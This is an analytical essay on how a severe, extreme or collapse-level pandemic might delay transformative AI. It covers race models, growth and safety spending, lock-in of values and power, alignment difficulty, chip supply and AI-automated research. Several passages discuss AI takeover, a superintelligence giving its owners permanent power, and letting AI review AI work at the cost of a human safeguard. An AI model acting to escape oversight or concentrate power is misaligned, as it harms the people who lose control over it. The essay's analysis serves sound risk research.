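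Armstrong and colleagues found that a race is safest when no team knows any team's capability, including its own. If countries lost contact, however, each team would still know its own capability. With two teams, and with both the importance of capability relative to safety (*μ*) and the enmity between teams (*e*) set at 0.5, their formulas give a 67% chance of disaster when everyone's capability is public and 78% when each team knows only its own. So a world in which rivals knew less about one another's capabilities could be more dangerous even if their enmity did not increase.

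Nobody can measure enmity or *μ*, so these numbers illustrate trade-offs but can't serve as forecasts. They also don't resolve the doubt about Tomasik's step, because the level of enmity is an input to the model, and the model doesn't include a pandemic's effect on it.

### Why a poorer world might buy less safety

Safety costs money, and people who are struggling may need it for other things. *Existential Risk and Growth* (Trammell and Aschenbrenner, 2024) models a society that decides how much consumption to give up each year to reduce the risk of existential catastrophe. As technology improves, people can consume more, but the risk grows unless they give some of that consumption up. In the main simulation, technology improves by 2% a year. Doubling the level of technology doubles the yearly risk, and giving up half of all possible consumption cuts the risk to a quarter.

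Richer people are willing to pay more for safety. Giving up 1% of their consumption hurts them less, because they would have spent it on things they hardly need, and they have more to lose because their lives are better. With the simulation's settings, a year of life is worth 2(√*C* − 1) years of consumption, where *C* is consumption per person as a multiple of the level at which life is only just worth living.

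*C* is about 9 today, so a year of life is worth about four years of consumption. That value would fall to about three years if consumption per person dropped by 30%, to 2.2 if it halved, and to one if it dropped by three-quarters.

A poorer society can be more or less safe, depending on when the setback happens. In the simulation, society spends nothing on safety until about 25 years from now, and the yearly risk rises with technology. After that, safety spending grows fast enough to bring the risk down. Economists call this kind of rise and fall a Kuznets curve. Before the peak, a temporary 30% fall in technology cuts the yearly risk by 30%, because there is less technology to cause harm and no safety spending to lose. After the peak, the same fall raises the yearly risk by about 7%.

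A lasting setback is worse because people have to live through dangerous years again. Trammell and Aschenbrenner calculate that jumping ten years ahead today would raise humanity's chance of long-run survival from roughly 65% by about 0.7 percentage points. The same calculation in reverse gives a loss of about 0.6 points for a ten-year setback and 2.5 points for a 75-year one. They also imagine a shock that returns the world to its state in 1924. The yearly risk might be much lower at first, but people would have to get through the past century's nuclear standoffs and biological dangers again.

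These losses are small. They are based on a general yearly risk of 0.1%, while several AI researchers estimate the chance of an AI catastrophe at 10% or more. If a 75-year setback lowered the danger from AI by even three percentage points, the gain would outweigh the 2.5-point loss in the simulation.

The simulation also fits AI badly, because much of AI's danger comes from developing new technology rather than living with existing technology. Trammell and Aschenbrenner model this kind of danger separately and find that faster progress can raise or lower it. For this kind of danger, a complete halt is always safest, but a pandemic would cause only a temporary one. In a later version of the paper, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025) stress that stagnation is not safe when risky technologies already exist, and that the growth rate with the lowest total risk is typically above zero.

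*The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) offers some support for the link between wealth and safety, stating that growth models in which societies increasingly put safety ahead of growth seem consistent with the data. According to a summary of his *High risk, low reward*, the philosopher David Thorstad objected that an early version of the Aschenbrenner model made risk depend on consumption, when the most worrying risks plausibly come from technology. The 2024 version of the model makes risk depend on technology.

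The argument also depends on consumption per person falling, and a pandemic reduces population as well as total output. Wages rose in Western Europe after the Black Death, when land became plentiful. A modern economy relies more on trade and specialised workers than on land, so survivors today would probably be poorer, at least for some years. But income per person could fall much less than total output.

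Carl Shulman, one of the researchers behind the race model, made a more damaging objection in the discussion of *Existential Risk and Economic Growth* (2019), a draft that Aschenbrenner posted under the name leopold. Shulman wrote that the draft's model treats safety policy as the choice of a single decision-maker acting for the whole world. Such a decision-maker would spend nothing on nuclear war, and would have prepared for Covid-19 after seeing SARS. Real governments compete, and each bears only a fraction of the global damage from the risks it takes. Shulman concluded that fear of falling behind can drive countries to build dangerous technology however rich they are.

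Trammell and Aschenbrenner accept that growth may help less, or even do harm, if policy is bad enough. Shulman's objection seems right for AI, where competition is a large part of the problem. Lost income would then matter mainly if it made countries more hostile or less able to reach agreements, so poverty and conflict are not separate dangers to add together.

In the same discussion, a commenter called riceissa challenged the growth model with Wei Dai's argument that slower growth leaves more time to make AI safe. Another commenter, Alex HT, replied that what matters is the resources people spend on safety, and that extra time isn't necessarily good for a society that is "poor and reckless". But Alex HT accepted that if AI arrives within the next 50 to 100 years, the long-run benefits of faster growth may never materialise. By the same logic, slower growth might do little harm to safety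 if AI arrived before society was rich enough to start spending on it. riceissa also asked about Yudkowsky's claim that work on unsafe AI is easier to divide among many people, and Alex HT answered that the model does not cover it.

### Culture, democracy and lock-in

In *How to Make the Future Better* (Forethought, 2025), the philosopher William MacAskill describes two ways a catastrophe short of extinction could do lasting harm. It could destroy existing democracies, which he thinks would be hard to replace because the world is more democratic today than we should expect if history ran again. It could also make culture less cooperative, less trusting, less impartial and less open to new moral ideas.

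Both claims are plausible, but MacAskill states them in a few lines and presents the second as what he "would expect". Historical evidence could test whether pandemics make people less trusting, but he does not discuss any there. His claim about democracy is another version of the lucky-draw argument that Beckstead used and has the same limits.

Tomasik's explanation for the change in culture is that people who are poor or frightened have less energy to spare for the suffering of others, especially that of beings as unfamiliar as conscious computer programs. But he notes that many of the people he knows who care most about suffering have been through severe trauma or depression themselves.

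Less trust would matter for AI even without a war. MacAskill thinks most leaders would prefer to slow down a burst of AI progress because it would threaten their own positions, but each country fears the other will cheat. As one solution, he considers that the United States could promise China a share of the power and benefits from advanced AI if China let it take the lead slowly and carefully. China would have to believe the promise and be able to check that it was kept. Such a deal would be much harder to make after a pandemic that each government blamed on the other.

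The lock-in argument is that worse values could have lasting effects if people held them during the years in which they shape AI, even if the culture later recovered as Europe did, which was far more democratic and peaceful in 1960 than in 1940. MacAskill describes how this could work. Whoever builds a superintelligence has to decide whose orders or which principles it follows, and by default the project's leaders would have the final say. If the AI then does almost all economically useful work, or gives its owners a decisive military advantage, those leaders may be able to decide what happens to everyone else. They could use that position to stay in power indefinitely. MacAskill and Assadi (2026) argue in *Beyond existential risk* that values, institutions and the distribution of power can all become locked in, with large effects on the long-run future.

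Suppose transformative AI would have arrived in 2040, and a pandemic delays it to 2050 but leaves politics harsh and suspicious until 2065. At most times in history, the harm would mostly end with that generation, but in this case someone would decide whom the AI obeys 15 years before politics recovered, and the effects of that decision could last. The delay avoids this problem only if it lasts longer than the damage to politics.

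By that test, a severe pandemic could be more dangerous than its size suggests, because AI might arrive while the political damage was at its worst. After a collapse, the rebuilt society's values would be the ones that mattered, and that society might have no democracies to inherit from.

Beckstead describes a similar danger, that an authoritarian regime might take root while science was stalled and then use advanced technology to make its power permanent. Tomasik cites a more hopeful theory from the economists Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson, who argue that countries run for the benefit of a small elite can grow only while they are far behind the technological frontier. If so, freer societies should usually reach advanced AI first. But a world recovering from a catastrophe might spend decades catching up with technology already invented, and elite-run countries can do well in those conditions.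 Tomasik also points to China as a technologically advanced country that is not a democracy.

The argument is weakest where it assumes that AI would make power permanent. Forethought presents that as a possibility, and it depends on one project getting far ahead of all the others. The danger also exists without a pandemic, so only the danger a pandemic adds counts against the benefits of delay. That addition could be small if the world is already heading towards a race won by a few companies or governments with few checks on them.

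Tomasik mentions a minority view that more authoritarian government might improve matters, because it could solve coordination problems and enforce safeguards. This has some merit if the main danger is an AI takeover, since a single dominant power would have no rival to race against and could go slowly. MacAskill makes a similar point about a project with a large lead, but warns that concentrating control makes permanent autocracy more likely. He prefers versions that divide power within the leading country, share it among a group of democracies, or bring the whole world into one project. All of these need working democracies or considerable international trust, and a pandemic might reduce both.

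## The case that only the date would change

Some people think a pandemic would only postpone the AI transition, and that whoever eventually built transformative AI would run about the same risk as people run now. This view concerns the risk from the transition itself, so someone can hold it and still think that a longer wait would expose humanity to more wars and epidemics.

### Recovery with nothing lost

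The view draws heavily on an older assumption that humanity and its prospects would recover from anything short of extinction. In 1984 the philosopher Derek Parfit compared peace, a war that kills 99% of people, and a war that kills everyone. As *Fruit-picking as an existential risk* recounts, he thought the difference between the two wars was "very much greater" than the difference between peace and the war that kills 99%. The usual reason is that survivors can rebuild, and their descendants can then have nearly everything humanity might otherwise have had. William MacAskill argues similarly in *What We Owe the Future*, where he puts the chance that humanity would eventually regain today's technology at well over 95%, even if a catastrophe left only eight million people alive.

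A pandemic would change only the date of transformative AI if people survived, their descendants regained advanced technology, and those descendants were as likely as we are to handle AI well. Most work on recovery concerns the first two conditions. Rodriguez studied whether the collapse of civilisation would lead fairly directly to extinction, and set aside the chance that survivors would stagnate for good or end up in a dystopia they could not escape. MacAskill's 95% is about regaining technology. That would bring back the danger from AI, so a high chance of recovery is a good reason to think that the transition would still happen, but it is very little evidence of how the transition would go.

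Parfit's ranking doesn't require humanity's prospects to survive a catastrophe intact either. Suppose a war that killed 99% of people destroyed a fifth of humanity's long-run prospects. Extinction would destroy the other four-fifths as well, an additional loss four times as large, so his ranking would still hold. But people who concluded from it that only extinction matters were ignoring the loss from such a war, which could be large.

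### Moving the dangers in time

People make a similar argument about economic growth. Faster growth brings dangerous technologies sooner, but it also brings the remedies sooner. The speed of growth therefore affects when the dangers arrive, but not how likely they are to kill people. On this view, a pandemic is just a large slowdown.

The argument applies better to a danger people face once than to one they face every year. An asteroid is about equally likely to hit the Earth in any year, so the total risk grows the longer people wait. The AI transition is more like an operation that a patient must have at some point. If one patient in ten dies from it, moving the date from March to June leaves the risk at one in ten, unless the patient's health or the surgeon changes.

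As the serial-time example showed, slowing capability and safety work equally doesn't change which comes first. For only the date to change, however, everything that affects the outcome must slow by the same factor, including politics and moral attitudes, which depend only partly on the economy. A pandemic kills researchers but leaves their computers and published papers intact, so it would be surprising if every kind of progress slowed equally.

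### Two kinds of coin

A better argument came up when MacAskill posted a draft essay for comment. He argued that if people built an aligned superintelligence and a catastrophe then set technology back by a century, they would have to develop AI and solve alignment again, and could fail the second time.

A commenter whom MacAskill thanked as Simon objected that this depends on the kind of risk alignment poses. He is probably Simon Goldstein, a philosopher at the University of Hong Kong whom Forethought lists as a visiting scholar. He called a risk chancy if it is like flipping a fair coin, and merely uncertain if it is like flipping a coin that has either two heads or two tails when nobody knows which.

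Before the first flip, a sensible person would accept the same bet on either coin. After a first flip of heads, the fair coin could still land tails next time, but the trick coin must have two heads and will always land heads. Simon thought alignment might be like the trick coin. Perhaps developers can solve it by brute force with enough data, and people don't know yet whether they can. If this approach worked once, it would work again.

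Ord, in *All of Toby_Ord's Comments + Replies*, called this a key point. He wrote that many existential risks are mainly a matter of what people don't know. That sometimes makes no difference to a decision about a single event, but it does when people may face the same risk twice. He added the complication that people can also be unsure how biased the coin is, and spread their belief over many possible biases. MacAskill agreed with Simon and accepted that the risk of failing at alignment should be lower on a second attempt than on the first.

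Simon's distinction differs from the economist Frank Knight's, which separates risks that people can put a number on from uncertainties that they can't. *Risk and uncertainty* asks whether Knight's distinction is a false dichotomy. Simon's holds either way, because both of his coins have a 50% chance of landing heads as far as anyone can tell beforehand.

His argument needs some adjustment to apply to a pandemic that comes before transformative AI. Nobody would have flipped the coin yet, so the survivors could not take comfort from an earlier success. But a trick coin gives the same result whenever someone flips it. If alignment is in fact easy, people will manage it whether they try in 2040 or 2140, and if it is impossible, they will fail on either date.

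Flipping a fair coin 20 years late might change the result, but the chance of heads is still one half. Similarly, if people's skill, patience or hostility can't change the odds that a first attempt at alignment succeeds, a pandemic changes only the date of the attempt, whatever those odds are.

Peter Salib, another commenter, argued that even a collapse might make little difference, because the survivors' descendants might rediscover today's knowledge of alignment even if the survivors lost it. Some current alignment methods closely resemble the methods that make AI capable. Reinforcement learning, which trains a system by rewarding good outputs, serves both purposes. A society that relearned how to build powerful AI might therefore relearn how to align it at about the same time. This argument assumes that today's methods would work on a superintelligence, which Salib said was uncertain.

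### Three kinds of world

Opinions on how hard alignment is have long covered the whole range. *Success without dignity*, an essay that predates today's models, said that aligning roughly human-level AI could plausibly be an "easy, trivial or nonexistent" problem or a fiendishly hard one.

Suppose there is a 40% chance that alignment is so easy that any society able to build transformative AI will align it, a 30% chance that it is too hard for any society, and a 30% chance that success depends on care and effort. In the last case, people would have a 60% chance of succeeding without a pandemic and a 40% chance after one. These figures are invented to show where the disagreement lies.

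| If alignment is | Probability | Chance of failure without a pandemic | Chance of failure after one | Added to total risk without a pandemic | Added to total risk after one |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 40% | 0% | 0% | 0 points | 0 points |
| Beyond reach | 30% | 100% | 100% | 30 points | 30 points |
| Dependent on care and effort | 30% | 40% | 60% | 12 points | 18 points |
| Total | 100% | | | 42% | 48% |

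The total risk rises by 6 percentage points, all from the worlds where care and effort matter. The change in risk is the probability of those worlds multiplied by the change in how often people fail in them. Here that is 0.3 × 0.2, or 0.06. If those worlds had a probability of only 5%, the same increase in the failure rate would add one point, and someone could fairly say that the pandemic had changed little except the date. At 90%, it would add 18 points.

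The example also limits how large an effect either side can claim. The risk would fall from 42% to 30% if the survivors handled AI perfectly, and rise to 60% if they always failed where care was needed.

A 70% chance that the pandemic makes no difference is little reason to ignore its effect on AI. The fixed worlds add the same 30 points whether or not the pandemic happens, so they drop out of the comparison. MacAskill made this point in his reply to Simon, writing that worlds nobody can change "aren't the interesting worlds" for someone deciding what to do. He noted that the same discount applies to alignment research, which also helps only where effort makes a difference. And 6 points is a lot, nearly twice the 1 in 30 chance that Ord gives for an existential catastrophe from engineered pandemics.

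One commenter disagreed that worlds where the outcome is fixed are uninteresting, arguing that if an AI takeover is unlikely whatever anyone does, other catastrophes become the main threat to a good future. That seems right, and it counts against seeing any benefit in delay. Where alignment is easy, a pandemic would put a good future at risk, and there would be no takeover for it to postpone.

### What would have to be true

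The odds might stay exactly the same if care and effort made no difference in any scenario. Alignment would then have to be so easy that a frightened, careless government would manage it, or so hard that a patient, well-run one would fail even with an extra century. That is a strong claim to make about a problem people understand poorly.

It also gets stronger as the pandemic gets larger. A severe pandemic would leave most of today's developers in place, so alignment would only need to be easy for people much like them. After a collapse, the builders could be almost anyone. In some worlds where alignment is easy for a present-day AI company, a less competent successor could still fail. The 40% in the example can't stay fixed while the range of possible builders grows.

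The same goes for "beyond reach". If it means that alignment is impossible in principle, extra time won't help. But if it means, as Yudkowsky and Soares intended, that people can't solve alignment in the 15 or 20 years they have, a delay might be what they need. Suppose the delay in the example let people succeed in a fifth of the worlds where they would otherwise have had no chance. Risk would fall by 6 points, enough to cancel the effect of worse handling.

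How hard alignment is may also depend on how people build AI. Simon's example of solving alignment by brute force requires enough data, and a society that had lost most of today's digital text might have to build AI differently. That could make alignment easier or harder.

Even if alignment is easy, an existential catastrophe could still happen. According to *Success without dignity*, stopping people from deploying dangerous systems once safe ones are possible is a separate problem. Lock-in is also possible with a perfectly obedient AI. If a pandemic raised the chance of lock-in from 5% to 10% in the worlds where alignment is easy, total risk would rise by another 2 percentage points.

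The odds could also stay the same because the survivors handled AI as well as people would have without the pandemic. MacAskill partly supports this. He doubts that the memory of a catastrophe would make later generations more careful, since he doesn't think the 1918 influenza left the world better prepared for Covid-19. A commenter replied that the response to Covid-19, with its very fast vaccines, was probably better than it would have been without earlier pandemics. Both points concern whether one pandemic prepares people for another, so they don't resolve Beckstead's doubt about lessons for other dangers. But even if nobody learned anything, the pandemic could still change who was in charge and how much they feared their rivals.

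If handling does change, the view is right only if the harms and benefits cancel exactly, which would be a coincidence. Someone could hold a more modest version without assuming this. They might expect large effects but have no idea which way they would go. If handling in the example were equally likely to improve or worsen by 20 percentage points, the best estimate of total risk would still be 42%, though the true figure would be either 36% or 48%.

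MacAskill is close to this position on part of the problem. He is "genuinely unsure" whether a catastrophe short of extinction makes later existential catastrophes more or less likely. He still expects the recovering civilisation to have worse values, but he says the case for this isn't very strong and there are obvious reasons why someone might be biased towards it. A person this unsure can reasonably use today's odds as a best guess for the world after a pandemic. They should revise that guess once they have decent evidence about how the survivors would behave, whereas someone already certain of the outcome would not.

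## How far a pandemic would slow AI

People arguing about delay mostly assume there would be one. That assumption is safe for a collapse but much less safe for a severe pandemic. Building AI takes researchers, chips, electricity and money. Mass death would reduce the supply of all four, some for much longer than others, but it would also give survivors new reasons to want AI.

### Fewer researchers

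Growth economists have a standard equation for how research produces new ideas, which goes back to the economist Charles Jones in the 1990s:

*g* = *k* × *L*ᵃ / *A*ᵇ

Here *g* is the yearly growth rate of technology, *L* is the amount of research labour, *A* is the current level of technology, and *k* is a constant. The exponent *a* is usually below 1, because researchers duplicate some of each other's work. If ideas get harder to find as technology advances, *b* is above 0, and growth slows unless research labour keeps rising. *AI in Science* (Codreanu, Imas and colleagues, 2026) describes the growing difficulty of finding ideas as a recent concern that many people hope AI will relieve.

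If an extreme pandemic killed 30% of AI researchers and *a* were 0.75, research labour would fall to 0.7 of its old level and progress would slow by about 23%, since 0.7^0.75 is about 0.77. Transformative AI that had been ten years away would then be about 13 years away. The value of *b* doesn't affect this delay, because each level of technology presents the same difficulty whenever people reach it. Losing 5% of researchers would slow progress by about 4%, adding about five months.

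Those figures assume that the number of researchers would otherwise have stayed the same. If it was growing by 20% a year and kept growing at that rate after the pandemic, the field would replace the lost 30% in about two years, and the delay would shrink from three years to about one and a half. But recruits are less experienced than the people they replace, and fear after the pandemic might slow their training.

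The equation also omits every input except labour. AI researchers need computers to run experiments, and the supply of computers is easier to interrupt than the supply of ideas.

### Chips, power and money

The chip industry depends on a few firms in a few places. Forethought lists Taiwan, the Netherlands, South Korea and Japan as having essential or nearly essential parts of the supply chain. Taiwan's TSMC makes most of the world's advanced processors, using machines that only the Dutch company ASML builds. South Korean companies make most of the fast memory that AI chips need, and Japanese companies supply many of the silicon wafers and chemicals. If one of these suppliers stopped producing, the rest of the world could not replace it quickly, because chip plants and their machines take years to build. TSMC has been building plants abroad, but the one in Germany is for much older types of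 chip.

How far a pandemic would slow AI depends more on the supply of new chips than on the chips already installed. The world's AI computing capacity doubles every seven months, according to an Epoch AI estimate listed in 80,000 Hours' *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?* (2026). At that rate, about half of all capacity is less than seven months old. If growth resumed at the old pace afterward, losing half of all capacity would set it back only seven months, and losing 90% about two years.

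A long interruption to production would slow AI more. If production stopped for two years, and capacity then doubled every 14 months for the next four, computing power would end up four years behind. This assumes the old rate of growth would have continued for all six years, which is doubtful.

Restarting chip production would depend on who survived. Suppose only ten people in the world know how to do one step in making advanced chips. If a pandemic kills 30% of people at random, the chance that all ten die is about six in a million. If it kills 90%, the chance is 35%. Chipmaking has many specialised steps. Somebody would probably still know how to do each of them after a pandemic that killed 30%, but some of that knowledge would almost certainly be lost if 90% died. The real risk to a small team is higher, since colleagues infect each other.

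Electricity would probably be a smaller problem than chips unless society collapsed. Data centres employ few people for their size, but they need constant power, cooling and spare parts. An extreme pandemic could cause blackouts while power workers were sick or afraid to come in. Later, far fewer people would be using electricity, and some of the spare supply could go to data centres. In a collapse, fuel deliveries would stop, most data centres would lose power within days or weeks, and the machines would slowly decay.

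Funding could disappear faster than the other inputs to AI development. AI companies pay for large training runs with revenue and with money from investors who expect that revenue to keep growing. Epoch AI's *An update on AI's most important number* describes revenue growth at the leading companies as robust in 2025 and faster in 2026. A pandemic that closed customers' businesses could end that expectation within weeks, before it had killed many researchers.

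### The economic damage from the 1918 influenza

The best evidence on what a deadly pandemic does to modern economies comes from the 1918 influenza. *The Coronavirus and the Great Influenza Pandemic* (Barro, Ursúa and Weng, 2020) estimates that the influenza killed 40 million people, or 2.1% of the world's population, which is less than GiveWell's 3–5%. The paper compares yearly economic growth in 42 countries from 1901 to 1929. It also counts each country's combat deaths to separate the influenza's economic effects from those of the First World War, which is possible because many countries had the influenza but stayed out of the war.

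For every 1% of the population that died, GDP per person fell by about 3%. At the worldwide death rate, that means a 6% fall in GDP per person, and the same method gives an 8% fall in consumption. The uncertainty is large, with a 95% confidence interval for the fall in GDP of about 1% to 11.5%. Barro and colleagues also could not tell whether the losses lasted, because their data are consistent with both a full recovery over the following eight years and no recovery.

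The economics group Policy Research in Macroeconomics argues that GDP figures for Europe and North America don't support a loss as large as 6%. That is a good reason not to apply the 6% figure to rich countries, but it conflicts with the study less than it seems to, because the study's estimate implies a smaller loss where fewer people died. The United States lost only 0.5% of its population, which implies a 1.5% fall in GDP per person. American GDP per person fell by 12% between 1918 and 1921, but the steepest drop came in 1921, long after most of the deaths, so the influenza was probably not the main cause.

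India, which lost 5.2% of its population, is a closer comparison for a severe pandemic. The study's formula predicts a 15.6% fall in GDP per person there, almost all of it from influenza, and the actual fall between 1916 and 1918 was 14.6%. But India's monsoon also failed in 1918, which makes this weaker evidence for the formula. If the formula holds, a pandemic that killed 5% of a country's people would cut its GDP per person by about 15% and its total output by about 19%. The formula isn't useful for an extreme pandemic, because at a 30% death rate it would predict a fall of nearly 90% in GDP per person, far outside anything in the data.

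Death rates in 1918–20 also varied widely between countries, and were relatively low in those that now matter most for AI. The pandemic killed 2.1% of the world's population, compared with 1.4% in Korea, 1.1% in Taiwan, 1.0% in Japan and 0.7% in the Netherlands. Poorer countries generally had higher death rates. If a severe pandemic followed the same pattern, the United States would lose a little over 1% of its population, and AI research might barely slow down. An engineered pathogen might not follow this pattern, especially if it spread through airports and medicine could do little against it.

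Two other results from the period point towards a larger effect on AI. The influenza killed unusually many healthy young adults, and AI researchers are mostly young. At the worldwide death rate, the estimates imply that inflation-adjusted stock returns were 28 percentage points lower. That result could be due to chance, but a fall of that size would make it hard to raise money for a large data centre.

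### The decades afterwards

The long-run effects look quite different. *Longer-run economic consequences of pandemics?* (Jordà, Singh and Taylor, 2021) covers 19 pandemics since the fourteenth century that each killed at least 100,000 people. Twenty years after a pandemic, Europe's natural rate of interest was about 1.5 percentage points lower than it would otherwise have been. This rate is roughly the return on safe investments, after inflation, that keeps saving and investment in balance. The result held without the Black Death and the 1918 influenza.

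Wars had the opposite effect. Jordà and colleagues think this is because wars destroy buildings and machines, which makes capital scarce and expensive. A pandemic kills workers but leaves buildings and machines intact, so labour becomes scarce and each survivor has more capital to work with. Frightened people also save more. British wages and English GDP per person both rose in the decades after pandemics.

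Lower interest rates and higher wages after a pandemic could help AI developers, by making capital cheaper and leaving customers short of labour, but these effects have been slow to appear. In the data from 1495 onwards, which leave out the Black Death, interest rates had hardly moved ten years after a pandemic, and wages were only about 3% higher, rising to about 7% after 20 years. If transformative AI is less than a decade away, most of these effects would come too late to influence it. They would matter more if the pandemic had already caused a long delay.

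The comparison has other limits. Most of the 19 pandemics struck farming economies, where a survivor could take over a dead neighbour's field in a way that nobody could take over a chip plant. Jordà and colleagues also treated every pandemic alike, because the death tolls are too uncertain to use as a measure of size, so their average doesn't show how the effects grow with the number of deaths.

### Covid-19

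Covid-19 is the only pandemic to have struck since AI became a large industry, and it caused no obvious delay. In May 2020, OpenAI published GPT-3, a language model more than a hundred times the size of its predecessor. Google's PaLM followed in April 2022 and took about eight times as much computation to train. Private investment in AI companies roughly doubled in 2021, helped by low interest rates and government spending. AI might still have advanced faster without the pandemic.

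The chip shortage is weaker evidence that the pandemic disrupted production than it seems. Carmakers cancelled chip orders in early 2020, while people stuck at home bought more computers and games consoles. When demand for cars recovered, chip plants had no spare capacity for the carmakers' orders. Some factories did close temporarily, but worldwide chip sales rose in 2020 and then grew by about a quarter in 2021, reaching a record that still fell short of demand.

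Covid-19 is a poor guide to a deadlier pandemic, though. It killed perhaps 0.1% to 0.3% of humanity, mostly people past working age. Taiwan and South Korea also kept infections low in 2020, so the most important chip plants never had to run while a dangerous disease spread through their staff. Quarantine might protect them again. Australia acted quickly in 1918 and kept the influenza out through the end of that year, and its final death rate was only 0.3%. But even if quarantine worked, the plants would still need parts and chemicals from countries that may have shut down.

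### Why survivors might push AI forward

When workers are scarce, wages tend to rise eventually, as they did after the Black Death, and machines that can replace workers become more valuable. A hospital that had lost a third of its doctors could have reason to try an AI system that diagnoses patients even before wages rose. Companies would also have reason to prefer software to workers because it doesn't fall ill or need to keep its distance from anyone.

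Governments might push in the same direction. The United States committed about $52 billion to domestic chipmaking, partly because of the Covid-19 chip shortage and partly because of its rivalry with China. After a much worse pandemic, leaders could treat AI as essential to medicine, economic recovery and defence, and give it first claim on electricity and skilled workers.

Governments could also pool existing chips. Forethought estimates that combining the stockpiles of different companies would roughly triple the computing power available for the biggest training runs. With capacity doubling every seven months, that equals about 11 months of normal growth. A government that took over these chips could therefore offset most of the effect of a one-year stoppage in chip production on its largest model. It could do this only once, and rival companies would have to give up their own projects.

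These forces would be strongest after a severe pandemic. After an extreme one, governments might want AI just as much but first have to spend several years restoring food supplies and hospitals.

### How much of the research AI already does

Losing human researchers also matters less as AI does more of their work. *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* (Anthropic, September 2026) proposes a way to track how much AI does. Anthropic staff sampled about 15,000 tasks from July, had the company's AI model Claude investigate how people and AI shared the work, and had a separate copy of Claude grade the level of automation. According to *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), from the Chinese technology site IT之家, Claude led about 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1% in February. It was at least a collaborator in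 over 90% of the work but did none of it entirely without people.

The table shows how much a 30% loss of people would slow research at different levels of automation. It uses the same equation and exponent as before and assumes that the AI systems keep working as usual. AI's share means its share of all research labour.

| AI's share of research labour | Research slows by | Delay if AI was ten years away | Delay if AI was two years away |
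|---|---|---|---|
| None | 23% | 3 years | 7 months |
| 26% | 17% | 2 years | 5 months |
| 50% | 11% | 16 months | 3 months |
| 90% | 2% | 3 months | 2 to 3 weeks |

A later pandemic would delay transformative AI less, because fewer years of work would remain and people would do less of that work. The human share of the work could fall quickly, given that Claude's share rose from almost nothing to a quarter in six months.

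But the table probably makes AI look like a better substitute for people than it is. Human review of code has become the bottleneck at Anthropic, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*. Suppose a project used to take ten days, and AI now does nine days of the work almost instantly, leaving one day of human review. If 30% of the reviewers die, the review takes about a day and a half. The project then moves 30% more slowly, whereas in the table the same loss slows research by only 2%.

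Evidence from 2026 suggests that people are still a serious bottleneck. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026) reports that AI made Anthropic's research significantly faster in August, though the company did not believe it was twice as fast. In October, Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) found no significant speedup in AI research as a whole, and reported that people were still involved even where AI had automated part of the work. Outside AI companies, the scientists whom Codreanu and colleagues surveyed saved nearly seven hours a week by using AI, but many had a growing backlog of untested hypotheses.

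Google's leaders have described AI's help with research more enthusiastically than the company's safety report does. Co-founder Sergey Brin said in October that Google's models had begun to help build their successors, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网 (*布林谈Gemini 4*, 2026). In November, Koray Kavukcuoglu, the head of Google DeepMind, called this a major factor in the quality and speed of recent releases (Faisal, *DeepMind Says Its AI Is Helping Build Itself*, 2026). The leaders and the report could both be right if AI's help was making up for research problems that were getting harder. Progress would then look steady but depend more and more on AI.

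The human bottleneck may not last. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* cites a test in which one of the company's models could complete tasks of at least 16 hours. 凤凰网 describes a set of interviews in which most of the researchers expected AI to start improving itself within three to 12 months. A company that had lost many of its reviewers could let AI review AI's work, which would save time but remove a safeguard.

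Even fully automated research would need chips and electricity. AI agents could keep designing experiments after their developers had died, but they could not repair a power line or deliver fuel without robots or people. Automation would therefore shorten the delay from a severe or extreme pandemic much more than the delay from a collapse.

### Plausible delays

The figures below are judgements, because no model covers all of these channels. The delays from different channels can't simply be added up, since researchers can work on better methods while they wait for chips.

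| Pandemic | Delay if AI was ten years away | Single best guess | Delay if AI was two years away |
|---|---|---|---|
| Severe (about 5% die) | None to 2 years | 6 months | None to 6 months |
| Extreme (about 30% die) | 2 to 10 years | 4 years | 6 months to 5 years |
| Collapse (90% or more die) | 30 to 300 years, or for ever | 100 years | About the same |

In a severe pandemic, the loss of researchers would delay transformative AI by only about five months. A crash in investment or a stoppage at the chip plants could stretch the delay to a year or two. If the main AI countries escaped the worst of the disease and their governments spent heavily on AI, it might arrive on time or even slightly early.

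The best guess for an extreme pandemic depends mainly on chip production. The earlier example assumed a two-year stoppage and four years of slow growth, which together caused a four-year delay. Those assumptions seem reasonable for an industry that had lost nearly a third of its staff and many of its suppliers. The delay could plausibly be ten years if fighting broke out around Taiwan or world trade failed to recover, or two years if governments protected the chip plants and AI could replace most of the lost researchers. If transformative AI was only two years away when the pandemic struck, the delay could be a matter of months, because developers might already have most of the computing power they needed.

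The range for a collapse is wide because the delay depends on how fast people rebuild an industrial economy. If 90% of researchers were lost, the equation would turn ten years into 56, but it assumes that laboratories, universities and chip plants still exist. A delay at the low end, thirty years, would require survivors to restore most modern technology within a generation. The high end, three centuries, is roughly the time from the first steam engines to today.

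## What would become of safety research during the delay

A delay makes AI safer only if safety knowledge gains on capability knowledge during the delay. One way to check is to compare how much safety work people would finish, with and without the pandemic, before AI becomes capable enough to be dangerous.

Suppose that level is ten years away, and measure safety work in years at today's pace. Without a pandemic, a field that stayed its present size would do ten years' worth. If an extreme pandemic delayed AI by four years, the field would do the same amount of work if it averaged 71% of its present pace over the 14 years. If a severe pandemic delayed AI by six months, it would have to average 95%. About 70% of people would survive the extreme pandemic and about 95% would survive the severe one, so a field that lost the same share of its people as the general population would do almost exactly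 as much work as it would have without a pandemic. Whether it did more would depend on the survivors' funding, recruits and access to models.

### Who does the work, and where

Stephen McAleese's *AI safety field growth analysis 2025* counts the equivalent of about 600 full-time people in technical safety research in September 2025, and another 500 in policy, advocacy and other non-technical safety work. In 2022, McAleese estimated 300 technical and 100 non-technical. The largest technical group listed in the 2025 analysis, at the British government's AI Security Institute, has 50 people.

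The count is rough, because McAleese found the organisations with an AI search tool, estimated their staff from their websites, and listed one group, Apart Research, twice. Commenters thought it missed dozens of organisations, along with academics who study safety without calling it that. Their criticism has some support, since only about one in six of the safety papers at two of the main machine-learning conferences of 2026 had a link to a known safety organisation or funder. The number of safety staff inside the AI companies does seem small, though. Olson (2026), in *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t*, reckoned that they might fit on a single transatlantic flight.

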